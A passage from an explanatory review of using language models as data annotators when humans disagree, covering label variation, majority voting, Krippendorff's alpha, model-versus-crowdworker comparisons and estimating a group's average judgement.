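# Replacing human annotators with language models when annotators disagree

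## How labels are made and why annotators disagree

Data annotation means attaching labels to raw material, such as comments, photographs or recordings, so that a computer program can learn from it or a researcher can count it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing part of this work because they cost less than people and give more uniform answers. On many tasks, though, careful people read the same item differently, and a single confident label from a model does not record the less common reading. How much that matters depends on where labels come from, what people use them for and why annotators (the people or models that assign labels) disagree.

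### From comment to gold label

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They describe four stages of labeling: designing the task, choosing annotators and collecting their labels, checking quality, and settling on the final labels.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) used the Gab Hate Corpus for its experiments. The corpus contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, including this one: "Agreed. Traitors deserve to be shot. PERIOD." Its codebook, the written definitions and rules for labelling, defines hate speech as language that dehumanises, attacks human dignity, derogates, incites violence or supports a hateful ideology. At least three annotators from a pool of 18 labelled each post. Many projects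 instead hire crowdworkers, who label items online for a fee per task, usually with little training.

A third of the annotators who saw this post called it hate speech. Majority voting, the most common way of combining labels, therefore gives it the gold label "not hate", which everyone who later uses the data treats as correct. Davani and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on the gold labels of other posts, and it labeled this one as hate. The scoring counts this as a full mistake, even though a third of the annotators gave the post the same label.

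Developers use labels to test models as well as to train classifiers. An accuracy score measures how often a model's outputs match somebody's gold labels. Chatbot companies pay people to rank answers to the same question, and train the chatbot towards the answers that people prefer. Social researchers label speeches, posts or documents to measure something about society. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team chose to label longer stretches of text to raise agreement among the coders. As a result, a remark that came up three times in an exchange counted only once, although repetition is part of how such remarks affect a listener.

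### Three sources of disagreement

Carelessness is the simplest source. A tired annotator clicks the wrong box, or goes by keywords without reading the sentence.

Ambiguity can come from the codebook or the text, and *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of each. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", annotators may tag Berlin as a place or as an organisation, unless the codebook has a rule for city names that stand for governments. A post with a reclaimed slur, an insult that its targets now use for themselves, may or may not be hate speech depending on who wrote it, so only information about the writer can resolve the ambiguity.

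Annotators' views can still differ when the text is plain and the rules are clear. Davani and colleagues cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists differed systematically from crowdworkers in how they labelled hate speech. In another study they cite, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and interpreted the tweets differently from graduate students. Disagreement that comes from ambiguity or differing views rather than carelessness is now called human label variation, a term Plank (2022) proposed in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*.

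If five people split 3 to 2 on whether a comment is offensive, the count doesn't show why they disagree, and the sensible response depends on the reason. If the two misread the comment, it makes sense to drop their labels. If the comment could be a joke or a threat and nothing shows which, it makes sense to look for more context. If the two hold a stricter view than the three of what people should put up with, it makes sense to record that people differ.

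In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided for each of 500 pairs of sentences whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open, and they explained every label in one sentence. A month or more later, each annotator saw all the explanations without names and judged whether they made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it.

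In one pair, a statement that a newspaper price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" was followed by the claim that newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5. The item looked ambiguous because two annotators had answered "open", one "implies" and one "contradicts". On the second reading, the annotators who had chosen "implies" and "contradicts" withdrew those labels. Two of the others still found the explanation for "contradicts" reasonable, so it is not always clear whether a label is a mistake or a defensible reading.

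Annotators rejected at least one of their own labels on 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). Without these errors, the items still had 1.50 different labels on average, down from 1.76. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so these rates do not apply to ordinary datasets. They still suggest that some disagreement is error and some is not.

A cheaper check is to give the same person the same item twice. Someone who changes their answer was careless or unsure, while someone who repeats it has a stable view or a stable misunderstanding. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. According to Harvey and colleagues, Abercrombie's team found such a check in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational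 linguistics. Misjudging why annotators disagree also harms the annotators. Harvey and colleagues describe project managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting large numbers of annotators and refusing to pay them, which does nothing to fix a task that was unclear to begin with.

### What a majority vote throws away

In the 3-to-2 case the gold label is "offensive". The label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label, is 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive". Entropy puts the spread of that distribution into one number:

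H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of label i. Here H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6) − (0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits. With two labels the maximum is 1 bit, at an even split. A 4-to-1 vote has an entropy of 0.72 and a unanimous vote has 0.

After majority voting, a comment that split annotators 3 to 2 looks identical in the dataset to one they labeled unanimously. The dataset no longer shows which label the minority chose, or that anyone disagreed. It also doesn't show who dissented, so its users can't notice if the same two people dissent on every comment about, say, religion.

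The gold label also depends on which annotators are chosen. If the wider population splits 60 to 40 on a comment, the majority of a randomly drawn panel of five will choose the less common label about 32% of the time. Davani and colleagues point out that in a large dataset, different panels can label one sentence as hate speech and another with the same contested phrase as not hate speech, and a classifier has to learn from both. Five votes also give only a rough estimate of the distribution. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) needed about 15 annotators per sentence before the relative shares settled in experiments with medical sentences.

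### Krippendorff's alpha

Annotation teams usually report agreement for the dataset as a whole, and a common measure is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the annotators. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if labels were assigned to items at random, with each label occurring as often as it does in the data. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

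In Krippendorff's example, two people label ten items with 0 or 1 and agree on six of them, so Dₒ is 0.4. Their twenty labels are fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.442 ≈ 0.095, which means that their 60 per cent agreement is barely better than chance.

Correcting for chance has a seemingly odd effect when one label is rare, as hate speech is in most collections of comments. Two annotators might label 100 comments and disagree on four.

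| | "Offensive" is common | "Offensive" is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "offensive" | 48 | 2 |
| Both choose "not offensive" | 48 | 94 |
| They differ | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Dₑ | 0.503 | 0.077 |
| Alpha | 0.92 | 0.48 |

When nearly every label is "not offensive", two random labels will nearly always match. Dₑ is therefore small, and the same four disagreements lower alpha far more. *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) gives a constructed example in which three teams estimate pilots' years of experience. The team that disagreed about only one of the seven pilots, and gave almost everyone the same rating, had the lowest alpha. The team that disagreed about all seven had the highest. Quarfoot and Levine regard this as a defect and recommend other indices, but alpha's behavior has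 some merit here. In the right-hand column above, the two annotators flagged six comments between them but agreed on only two of those. That should worry anyone who cares mainly about finding offensive comments, however high the raw agreement is.

A more serious limit here is that alpha counts all disagreement alike, whatever its source. In the sentence-pair study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, alpha was 0.35 at first and 0.50 after annotators withdrew their own errors. Social scientists often require 0.8, and at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions, so the data would still fail with every self-identified error removed. High agreement also proves less than teams tend to assume, because annotators can share a misreading. Five runs of a model that never changes its label for a comment would reach an alpha of 1, however people would label the comments.

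### Four ways to bring in a model

Every researcher Harvey and colleagues interviewed had struggled to choose between experts, crowdworkers, AI and some mixture of them. Researchers can use a model in the labeling pipeline in four ways, which affect the two dissenters in the 3-to-2 case quite differently.

A team can give the model the codebook and the items and use only its labels. Each comment then gets a single label, such as "offensive", with no distribution. This loses more information than majority voting, because a project that votes can still keep and publish its raw votes. When only the model labels, nobody collects the votes of a 40% minority who would have disagreed.

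The team can also use the model as one of the annotators. Xu and Jurgens describe CROWDLAB, a method that treats a classifier's predictions as one more annotator's labels. The effect on the minority reading depends on which labels the model chooses. If it always chooses the majority label and replaces one of the five people at random, the expected minority share falls from 40% to 32%.

In a third arrangement, the model suggests labels and people review them. Because the reviewers all see suggestions from the same model, their judgements are no longer independent of the model or of one another. A reviewer who accepts the label "offensive" may agree with it or may just see no strong reason to object, and the dataset records the same label in either case.

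Finally, the model can label the easy items while people label the rest. Davani and colleagues suggested a similar approach for content moderation, in which uncertain items go to human moderators. The two dissenters still have a say only if the method for picking out items that will divide people selects their comment.

The researchers interviewed found that AI annotators made fewer errors than people, but that the errors were harder to explain. Two of them were struggling to stop crowdworkers from secretly using language models, so a project can end up with model-generated labels unintentionally. Harvey and colleagues also argue that some labels are wrong because of who gave them. If the task is to find out which answers people prefer, a model-generated preference is the wrong data even when it matches what people prefer.

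### From noise to information

For a long time, researchers treated disagreement as a fault to correct. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that assumes each item has one hidden true label and estimates both that label and each annotator's error rate. The method therefore counts any departure from the estimated label as an annotator error. Many later methods build on it.

Aroyo and Welty challenged the assumption in 2015. They had asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expresses between two medical terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split between "treats" and "prevents" on a sentence saying that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. The split reflects real vagueness in that sentence about how antibiotics relate to typhus. Aroyo and Welty wrote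 that disagreement is "not noise but signal" and proposed keeping the whole vector of votes for each sentence. They also argued that truth outside mathematics is relative, a much broader claim than these examples require.

Davani and colleagues applied the idea to training. Their model had a separate output for each annotator and then took the majority. On the Gab posts, it predicted the majority label better than a classifier trained only on gold labels, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 59.5 against 57.3 out of 100. Results on six emotion-labelling tasks were mixed. On nearly every task, though, the spread among the model's outputs tracked human disagreement better than standard measures of a classifier's confidence did.

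Plank brought these points together in 2022. She preferred the term "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the competing views cannot all be right. She also noticed that most papers proposing methods for learning from varied labels still tested those methods against gold labels, so the tests did not reward a model for predicting the spread of labels correctly. These observations led readily to the argument that annotators' disagreement belongs in the data.

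Annotation practice has changed more slowly. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading venues and still found practices that contribute to a "consensus trap", in which human disagreement is treated as technical noise. Three of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that items in their own data were genuinely ambiguous, but they gave each one a single gold label because the next step of the project required it.

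## The case for replacing crowdworkers with language models

Many projects need one label per item and pay crowdworkers to provide it. Advocates of replacement argue that a language model now serves these projects better because it costs less, repeats its answers more reliably and agrees with careful readers more often than crowdworkers do. They can accept that people read texts differently. They compare the model with the labels a project would realistically get without it, which often come from a few strangers paid some cents per item and seldom from a panel of attentive experts.

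### The first comparisons

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) made this case within months of ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles for relevance, topic, stance and framing. Both followed the codebooks written for the study's research assistants. Measured against the assistants' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers. Two crowdworkers gave a text the same label 56% of the time, while two assistants did so 79% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% of the time at the default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and 97% at a lower one.

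The 97% measures how consistently ChatGPT labels the same text, whereas the 79% measures agreement between two different people, so the figures are not directly comparable. Gilardi and colleagues also scored accuracy only on texts that both assistants had labelled the same way. With agreement at 79%, this excluded roughly a fifth of the texts, the ones on which the assistants disagreed. Even on the rest, ChatGPT's accuracy on the yes-or-no question of relevance ranged from 59% to 83%, depending on the dataset.

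*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on a question with a known answer, so nobody's opinion had to serve as the standard. The model read 500 tweets by US senators and guessed each writer's party. It was more accurate than two political scientists, every individual crowdworker and the most common answer among the ten crowdworkers who labelled each tweet. Some guesses required background knowledge. For example, one tweet praised an unnamed neighbour and mother who could soon join the country's highest court. GPT-4 connected it with Amy Coney Barrett, whom Donald Trump had nominated, and correctly answered "Republican", as did seven of the ten crowdworkers. The result is good evidence that a model can use context that a short text leaves out. But a senator's party is a matter of record,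 so a dissenting guess is wrong in a way that a dissenting view on whether a comment is offensive is not.

In an early critique, *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, Reiss (2023) asked ChatGPT to separate news from other website texts. Slightly rewording the prompt or repeating the same input could change the label, and consistency could fall below the usual scientific thresholds. Törnberg answered that Reiss had not held people to the same standard, and reported a much higher Krippendorff's alpha across GPT-4's runs than across human coders. His comparison doesn't address the effect of wording, because he used one prompt throughout. Like Reiss, he urged researchers to validate a model on each new task.

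*Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2023) presents a harder case for advocates of replacement. Three trained assistants marked whether tweets from US news outlets were political and whether they featured an "exemplar", meaning a person mentioned in connection with the story. The assistants agreed well on both questions, with alphas of 0.86 and 0.84. GPT-4 did as well as any method on the first question, but on the second, with a generic prompt and no examples, it found only about one exemplar in ten. A small classifier trained on human labels matched or beat every chatbot on both tasks. The models are old now, but the result still matters because GPT-4 failed at a question that trained people found clear.

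### A better-run crowd, and what it cost

Other critics thought the models in the early studies had beaten a badly managed crowd. Researchers had collected only one or two labels per item, kept careless workers, or skipped the statistical methods that combine many weak judgements into a stronger one. Some had also used datasets that were online before the models' training ended, so the models could have seen the answers.

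In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to give crowdworkers a fair test. They had 415 MTurk workers sort 3,177 segments of recent scientific abstracts into five categories, such as background, method and finding. Each segment got 20 labels through a basic interface and 20 through a more carefully designed one. After each batch, the researchers checked a sample and removed workers who did poorly. They used a biomedical expert's labels as the gold standard.

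With the better interface, a plain majority vote was right only 44.2% of the time. Excluding the removed workers and weighting the others by their estimated reliability raised this by 37 points to 81.5%, the crowd's best result and only two points below GPT-4's 83.6%. A computer scientist who knew the categories well reached 85.9%. When He and colleagues added GPT-4's labels to the pool as if they came from one more worker, accuracy rose to 87.5%, because the crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. But only two of the 16 combinations they tried beat GPT-4 alone.

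Cost is the least disputed part of the case, though the size of the saving depends on what is counted. Gilardi et al. paid less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price. He et al. spent $16.94 per abstract on crowdworkers and $0.61 on GPT-4, a ratio of about 28, but that paid for forty workers and only ten runs of the model. Each worker cost about 42 cents per abstract and each model run about 6 cents, a ratio of seven. The saving is therefore largest for projects that would otherwise hire many people per item. Neither sum includes the two experts who labelled all 200 abstracts as a check, and any project that validates its labels has a similar expense whether it uses crowdworkers or a model. These prices are also from 2023.

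Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, compared twelve early studies. In one, model labels cut costs by 50% to 96%, and in another, a model working with medical experts cut labelling time by 58%. They also noted that researchers in ten of the studies assumed each item has one true label, and in nine of those the researchers saw potential in models as annotators. Researchers in the other two studies compared models with the spread of human opinion and did not consider the models ready.

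### Fourteen studies without a gold label

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, ask whether models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, and whether models and people disagree over the same texts. They do not assume that anyone's labels are correct.

They used 14 published political science studies that had sorted texts into categories. Thirteen came from three leading journals. The researchers added the other, on climate change as a security threat, because they expected the concept to be difficult for models. From each study they took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a World Bank loan condition concerns fiscal policy, and drew 100 texts at random. They wrote one codebook per study from the description in the published article, with help from OpenAI's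 GPT-5.5. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, applied these codebooks. The three researchers, all doctoral students, also applied them, without discussing difficult cases. Each of 165 crowdworkers also coded 20 texts from a single study.

Agreement among the three coders varied widely, with an alpha of 0.87 for attacks in campaign messages and −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. Nakamura and colleagues therefore split the studies in half.

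| | Seven higher-agreement studies | Seven lower-agreement studies |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and the coders, for 12 of 13 models | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Model matches one coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Model matches one coder when the other two differ | 66% | 65% |
| Spread of model labels when the coders are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
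| Spread of model labels when the coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

All the models except Mistral 7B, the oldest and one of the smallest, agreed with the coders roughly as well as the coders agreed with one another. These models did worse on the studies where the coders also did worse.

The last two rows use Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. A 12-to-1 split among the 13 models gives 0.14, and an 11-to-2 split gives 0.26. So the models were close to unanimous on most texts that the coders had labelled unanimously, and noticeably more divided on the 395 of 1,400 texts on which the coders disagreed.

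One such text is a United Nations speech in which the Maldives called climate change a threat to its people's survival but did not mention security. The codebook lists this kind of statement as borderline. Another is a British minister's praise for a colleague's "distinguished record" of campaigning for a local hospital, which could be emotive rhetoric or ordinary parliamentary courtesy. Two attentive readers, or two models, could apply the same rule to these passages and reach different conclusions.

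### When a model and a person differ

Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model's label differs from a person's, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the coding rule may allow both labels. Researchers usually count each mismatch as a model error, but they can't tell which explanation is right from one set of human labels. With several coders, they can at least see whether people also disagree about the text. If people disagree with each other about as often as the model disagrees with them, there is no good reason to attribute the mismatches only to model error. In the one study where Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook, clearer rules raised agreement, as we would expect if the original rules allowed more than one label.

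They conclude that agreement figures give researchers little reason to prefer attentive human coders on quality alone. Their conclusion allows for model errors, and they advise researchers to drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. When a model rejects a label that three people chose independently, the model is probably wrong.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how much of a model's annotation error comes from the task and how much from the model. They give the model's instructions to two new human annotators and compare their labels and the model's with existing gold labels. If h is the human error rate and m the model's, they attribute a share h/(h + m) of the model's errors to the task and the rest to the model. They do this separately for near misses and for larger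 errors on an ordered scale. If people miss the gold label on 20% of items and the model misses it on 30%, then 12 of the model's 30 points come from the task and 18 from the model. The formula is rough. It would attribute half of a model's errors to the model even if the model's error rate matched the human rate. It also uses overall rates, without checking whether people and the model made errors on the same items. The item-by-item comparison by Nakamura and colleagues is better evidence on that point.

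### What equal agreement leaves open

The human coding in the 14-study comparison was weak by the standards of the field. Coding teams normally train together, try out the codebook and settle their differences before they start. The three authors did none of this, because the models would not have had access to any understanding they reached in discussion. That made the comparison fair, but it also gave the models an easier standard to match, and the authors acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. The alphas of the trained assistants in the exemplar study show how large the difference can be, although the questions were not the same. The three authors also knew their own hypotheses.

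Some of their additional checks are reassuring. In three of the studies, the original researchers' labels were available for the same question, and the authors differed from those labels no more than from one another. They also repeated the exercise on three other datasets, using detailed codebooks that other researchers had written. One of these has three categories and another, on political violence in Pakistan, has twelve, so the finding is not based only on yes-or-no questions. On the violence data, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, compared with 0.46 for the authors. Weaker models did not always do as well.

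The more basic problem is that average agreement does not show whose readings the model's labels leave out. Suppose three people label 100 comments. All three agree on 70, and the same person dissents on the other 30. The first two agree with each other on every comment and with the dissenter on 70%, so their average agreement is 80%. A model that always gives the majority label matches the first two people on every comment and the dissenter on 70%, for an average of 90%. The model agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, but its labels leave out the dissenter's reading of all 30 contested comments.

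In the lower-agreement studies, models agreed with the coders slightly better than the coders agreed with each other. This may be because models make fewer slips or because they tend to side with the majority, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations. When Nakamura and colleagues replaced individual coders' labels with the coders' majority vote, alpha between models and people rose by 0.08. They note that this doesn't necessarily mean the labels were more accurate, since a vote can override a defensible minority reading.

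The spread of the models' labels raises a similar doubt. Three people who disagree on a yes-or-no question can only split 2 to 1, which gives a Gini impurity of 0.44. On those same texts the models averaged about 0.25, close to an 11-to-2 split. This does not prove that the models were too uniform, because three coders are too few to establish how a larger group would divide. The models' disagreement did help identify contested texts, but it did not reproduce the human split. A project that runs only one model would lack even that signal unless it varied the prompt or repeated the run, and this would work only with some models.

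### How good are the crowdworkers?

Advocates claim that models do better than crowdworkers, which can be true even if models fall short of a trained team. The 14-study project supports this claim. On the 20 texts per study that crowdworkers coded, the average alpha with the three authors was 0.33 for models and 0.20 for crowdworkers, and models scored higher in 11 of the 14 studies. For each study, Nakamura and colleagues had chosen the ten texts on which models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, so the figures don't describe an ordinary sample.

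For two of the studies, five specialists with doctorates labelled the same texts. The table gives the share of identical labels.

| | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Specialist and author | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Specialist and model | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| Specialist and crowdworker | 68.3% | 65.8% |

The case for models looks strong on the easier texts, where crowdworkers missed labels that specialists, authors and models nearly all agreed on. But on the contested texts, where the choice of annotator matters most, the crowdworkers came closest to the specialists. That result comes from only 20 texts, so it may be due to chance.

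Trained students can be a weak baseline too. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 language students classify sentences from TED talks by whether they expressed feelings, judged people's behaviour or evaluated things. Even after a semester of practice, the students did not reach high agreement. The models' labels agreed best with a trained linguist's. But the students were not native speakers of English, and the gold standard was again one person's reading.

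Crowdworkers further weaken the human baseline by secretly using models, which two of the researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues were struggling to stop. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey on drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected model use if someone copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. By these criteria, 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific, a platform for academic studies, and 83.7% of the 49 on MTurk had used a model.

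Countermeasures had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. When they disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, they still estimated that at least 27.5% of participants had used a model, and 29.4% of the responses were of low quality, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy. The earlier estimates they collect, which come from various methods and tasks, range from about 21% to 46% of participants. Researchers have begun to worry about their own surveys too. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveys researchers on whether they have seen crowdworkers use models, and its questionnaire also asks whether the respondent used generative AI to fill it in.

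Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, and their survey asked for written answers. People who label comments by clicking "yes" or "no" don't paste anything, so the same criteria would miss most model use in labelling, and its extent is unknown. The 165 crowdworkers in the 14-study project probably did not rely on models much. In the two studies with specialists, the crowdworkers matched the models only 68% of the time on texts where the models were almost unanimous, which would be unlikely if copying were widespread. Nakamura and colleagues had also disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots.

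When crowdworkers use models, the case for replacing them becomes stronger in one way, because the project pays more for model labels than it would by running a model itself, and it doesn't know which model or prompt produced them. It also lacks the human variation it believes it has collected. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the suspected model answers were more alike in meaning than the others. But the difference between 8% and 84% suggests that changing platforms could solve much of the problem while keeping human annotators. Gilardi and colleagues, Törnberg, and He and colleagues all recruited their crowdworkers on MTurk, and Törnberg's workers guessed senators' parties no better than chance before he added strict checks.

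## The case that a model can estimate a group's average judgement

The comparisons so far count how often a model's label matches somebody else's. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead want to estimate the share of a group, such as women in the United States, who would call a comment toxic. Measuring this share exactly would require asking every member, so a project has to poll a few members or ask a person or a model to guess, and each method has some error. They argue that the project should use the method with the least error, and that on a small budget this is often the model.

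Unlike a gold label, an estimate that 30% of women find a comment toxic keeps the minority reading in view.

### What people and models are estimating

For an item x and a group g, the target is

f*(x, g) = E[Yₕ(x)]

where h is a randomly chosen member of the group and Yₕ(x) is that member's own judgement, 1 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic". E means the average over the whole group, so f* is the share of members who would answer "toxic".

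Amin and colleagues call the task of estimating this share "perspective-taking". In direct annotation, members of the group give their own judgement. A woman knows what she thinks of a comment, but she has to guess what other women think, and so does a model. Her own yes-or-no answer can also serve as an estimate of the share. That estimate is crude because it can only be 0% or 100%.

If a project averages k estimates from the same kind of source, its expected squared error is

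MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias, the amount by which estimates from this source miss the true share on average. V is the variance, which measures how widely single estimates scatter around their average. γ is the correlation between two estimators' remaining errors.

Squared bias, μ², stays the same no matter how many estimates the project collects. The correlation floor, γV, comes from errors that the estimators share. For example, ten people recruited from one online forum may all misjudge a comment in the same direction, and averaging their guesses would not remove that error. The reducible variance, (1 − γ)V / k, comes from errors specific to each estimator, and it shrinks as the number of estimates, k, grows.

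In an invented example, 30% of a group find a comment toxic. One randomly chosen member's answer is an unbiased estimate of that share, so its mean squared error equals its variance, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model whose estimates have a bias of 20 percentage points and a standard deviation of 5 points has a mean squared error of 0.2² + 0.05² = 0.0425.

| Source of the estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
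|---|---|---|---|
| One member's own answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average of 5 members | 0 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Average of 50 members | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| One model estimate | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| Average of 100 independent model estimates | 0.04 | 0.000025 | 0.040 |

The model is badly biased but still estimates the group's average judgement about as well as five members do. Fifty members have a tenth of its error, and running the model a hundred times hardly helps. The result also depends on how contested the comment is. If only 2% of the group found it toxic, one member's answer would have a variance of about 0.02, and a single person would be more accurate than a model with the same bias and scatter.

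### One model against a few people

The main experiment builds on data from Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*. They selected 120 social network comments, half aimed at women and half at men, with equal numbers from the low, middle and high ranges of predicted toxicity. They recruited 274 women and 272 men on Prolific, who each rated 24 comments on a five-point scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic". At least 50 women and 50 men rated each comment. The reference value for each group was the share of its raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" for that comment.

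Another 258 people then guessed these shares. Their guesses varied less than direct answers but were much more biased, because people tended to guess too low for toxic comments and too high for healthy ones. When the two cost the same, direct answers from the group gave a smaller error at every budget that Duan and colleagues tried. Guesses from outsiders helped only when group members were expensive to recruit and the budget was small. Even then, the best estimates usually came from combining many cheap guesses with one to three direct answers per comment.

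Amin and colleagues gave the same guessing task to models from several families, including OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen. They also recruited 97 non-binary participants, some to rate the comments and others to guess how non-binary people would rate them. The models saw no ratings. For all three gender groups, a single estimate from the GPT models had a smaller error than a single person's guess, with less bias and far less variance. For women, where the comparison with direct answers is clearest, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

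Many projects can afford roughly that many raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) notes that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. A project that wants to know how women in general would judge a comment may therefore do as well with a good model if it can pay only three women, but it would do better to ask the women if it can pay ten.

Whether a model did better than human guessers depended on which model was used, and larger models were not always better. Defining toxicity and the five steps on the scale in the prompt generally helped OpenAI's open-weight models, but adding three worked examples made the stronger GPT-5.1 less accurate. A team can't know which of these effects applies to its own task without some direct answers to compare with.

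Amin and colleagues also suggest why people guess a group's judgements poorly. People may know an unrepresentative part of the group and may project their own standards onto the whole group. If each of these mistakes lowers a man's guess about women by 10 points, the combined bias is 20 points. Its square is 0.04, twice the 0.02 obtained by squaring each bias separately and adding the results. The researchers expect this compounding to be weaker in models, because a model's knowledge of a group and its way of turning that knowledge into a number come largely from different stages of training.

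The data only partly fit this explanation. Guesses about the other gender were worse, but mainly when women guessed men's judgements, and the experiment did not measure the two mistakes separately. The finding that the models had less error doesn't depend on the explanation.

### What an estimate is worth with newer models

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of squared-error comparison to opinion surveys. By their definition, a model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of r randomly chosen people. The model in the illustration above would be worth 0.21 / 0.0425, or about 4.9 respondents.

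Bang and colleagues asked sixteen models to estimate the share of people choosing each answer to survey questions. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth 6 to 23 respondents, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked highest. On 250 poll questions asked after the models' training had ended, they were worth 7 to 49. The researchers also ran a test closer to annotation, with 130 prompts for which at least 26 people had each compared four chatbot answers. On this test, twelve models were worth 5 to 14 annotators.

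The newer figures support the case more strongly than the earlier figure of three to five women, although the tasks differ. But even an uninformed guess scores well on this kind of measure. On the older surveys, giving every answer option an equal share, with no knowledge of the question, is as accurate as a sample of 4.4 respondents, because a single respondent's answer is a poor guide to a percentage. This baseline is probably lower for the toxicity comments. If the true shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, always guessing 50% would be as accurate as two direct labels.

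Worth is also an average over many questions. For the best model, a tenth of the older survey questions accounted for about half of the total squared error. A project could therefore get good estimates for most items and very bad ones for a few, without being able to tell from the model's score which estimates were bad.

Evidence on social norms also suggests that a model can estimate a group's average judgement, but it is easier to overinterpret. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate it is to do things such as cry on a bus or read in church. Each of four models came closer to the average rating than at least 96% of participants, and GPT-4.5 came closer than every participant.

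The models, however, had to predict the average, while the participants gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a judgement of appropriateness is partly a report on a shared norm. That is plausible for judgements about shouting in church. Still, someone who knows the norm perfectly but is more tolerant than most people will score badly on this test. The result shows that the models predict averages well, but it is weak evidence that people would do worse at the same task.

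### Smaller and rarer groups

A model learns what a group thinks mostly from text, so Amin and colleagues expected its estimates to be worse for groups that get little coverage in that text. To test this, they used DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset by Aroyo and colleagues.

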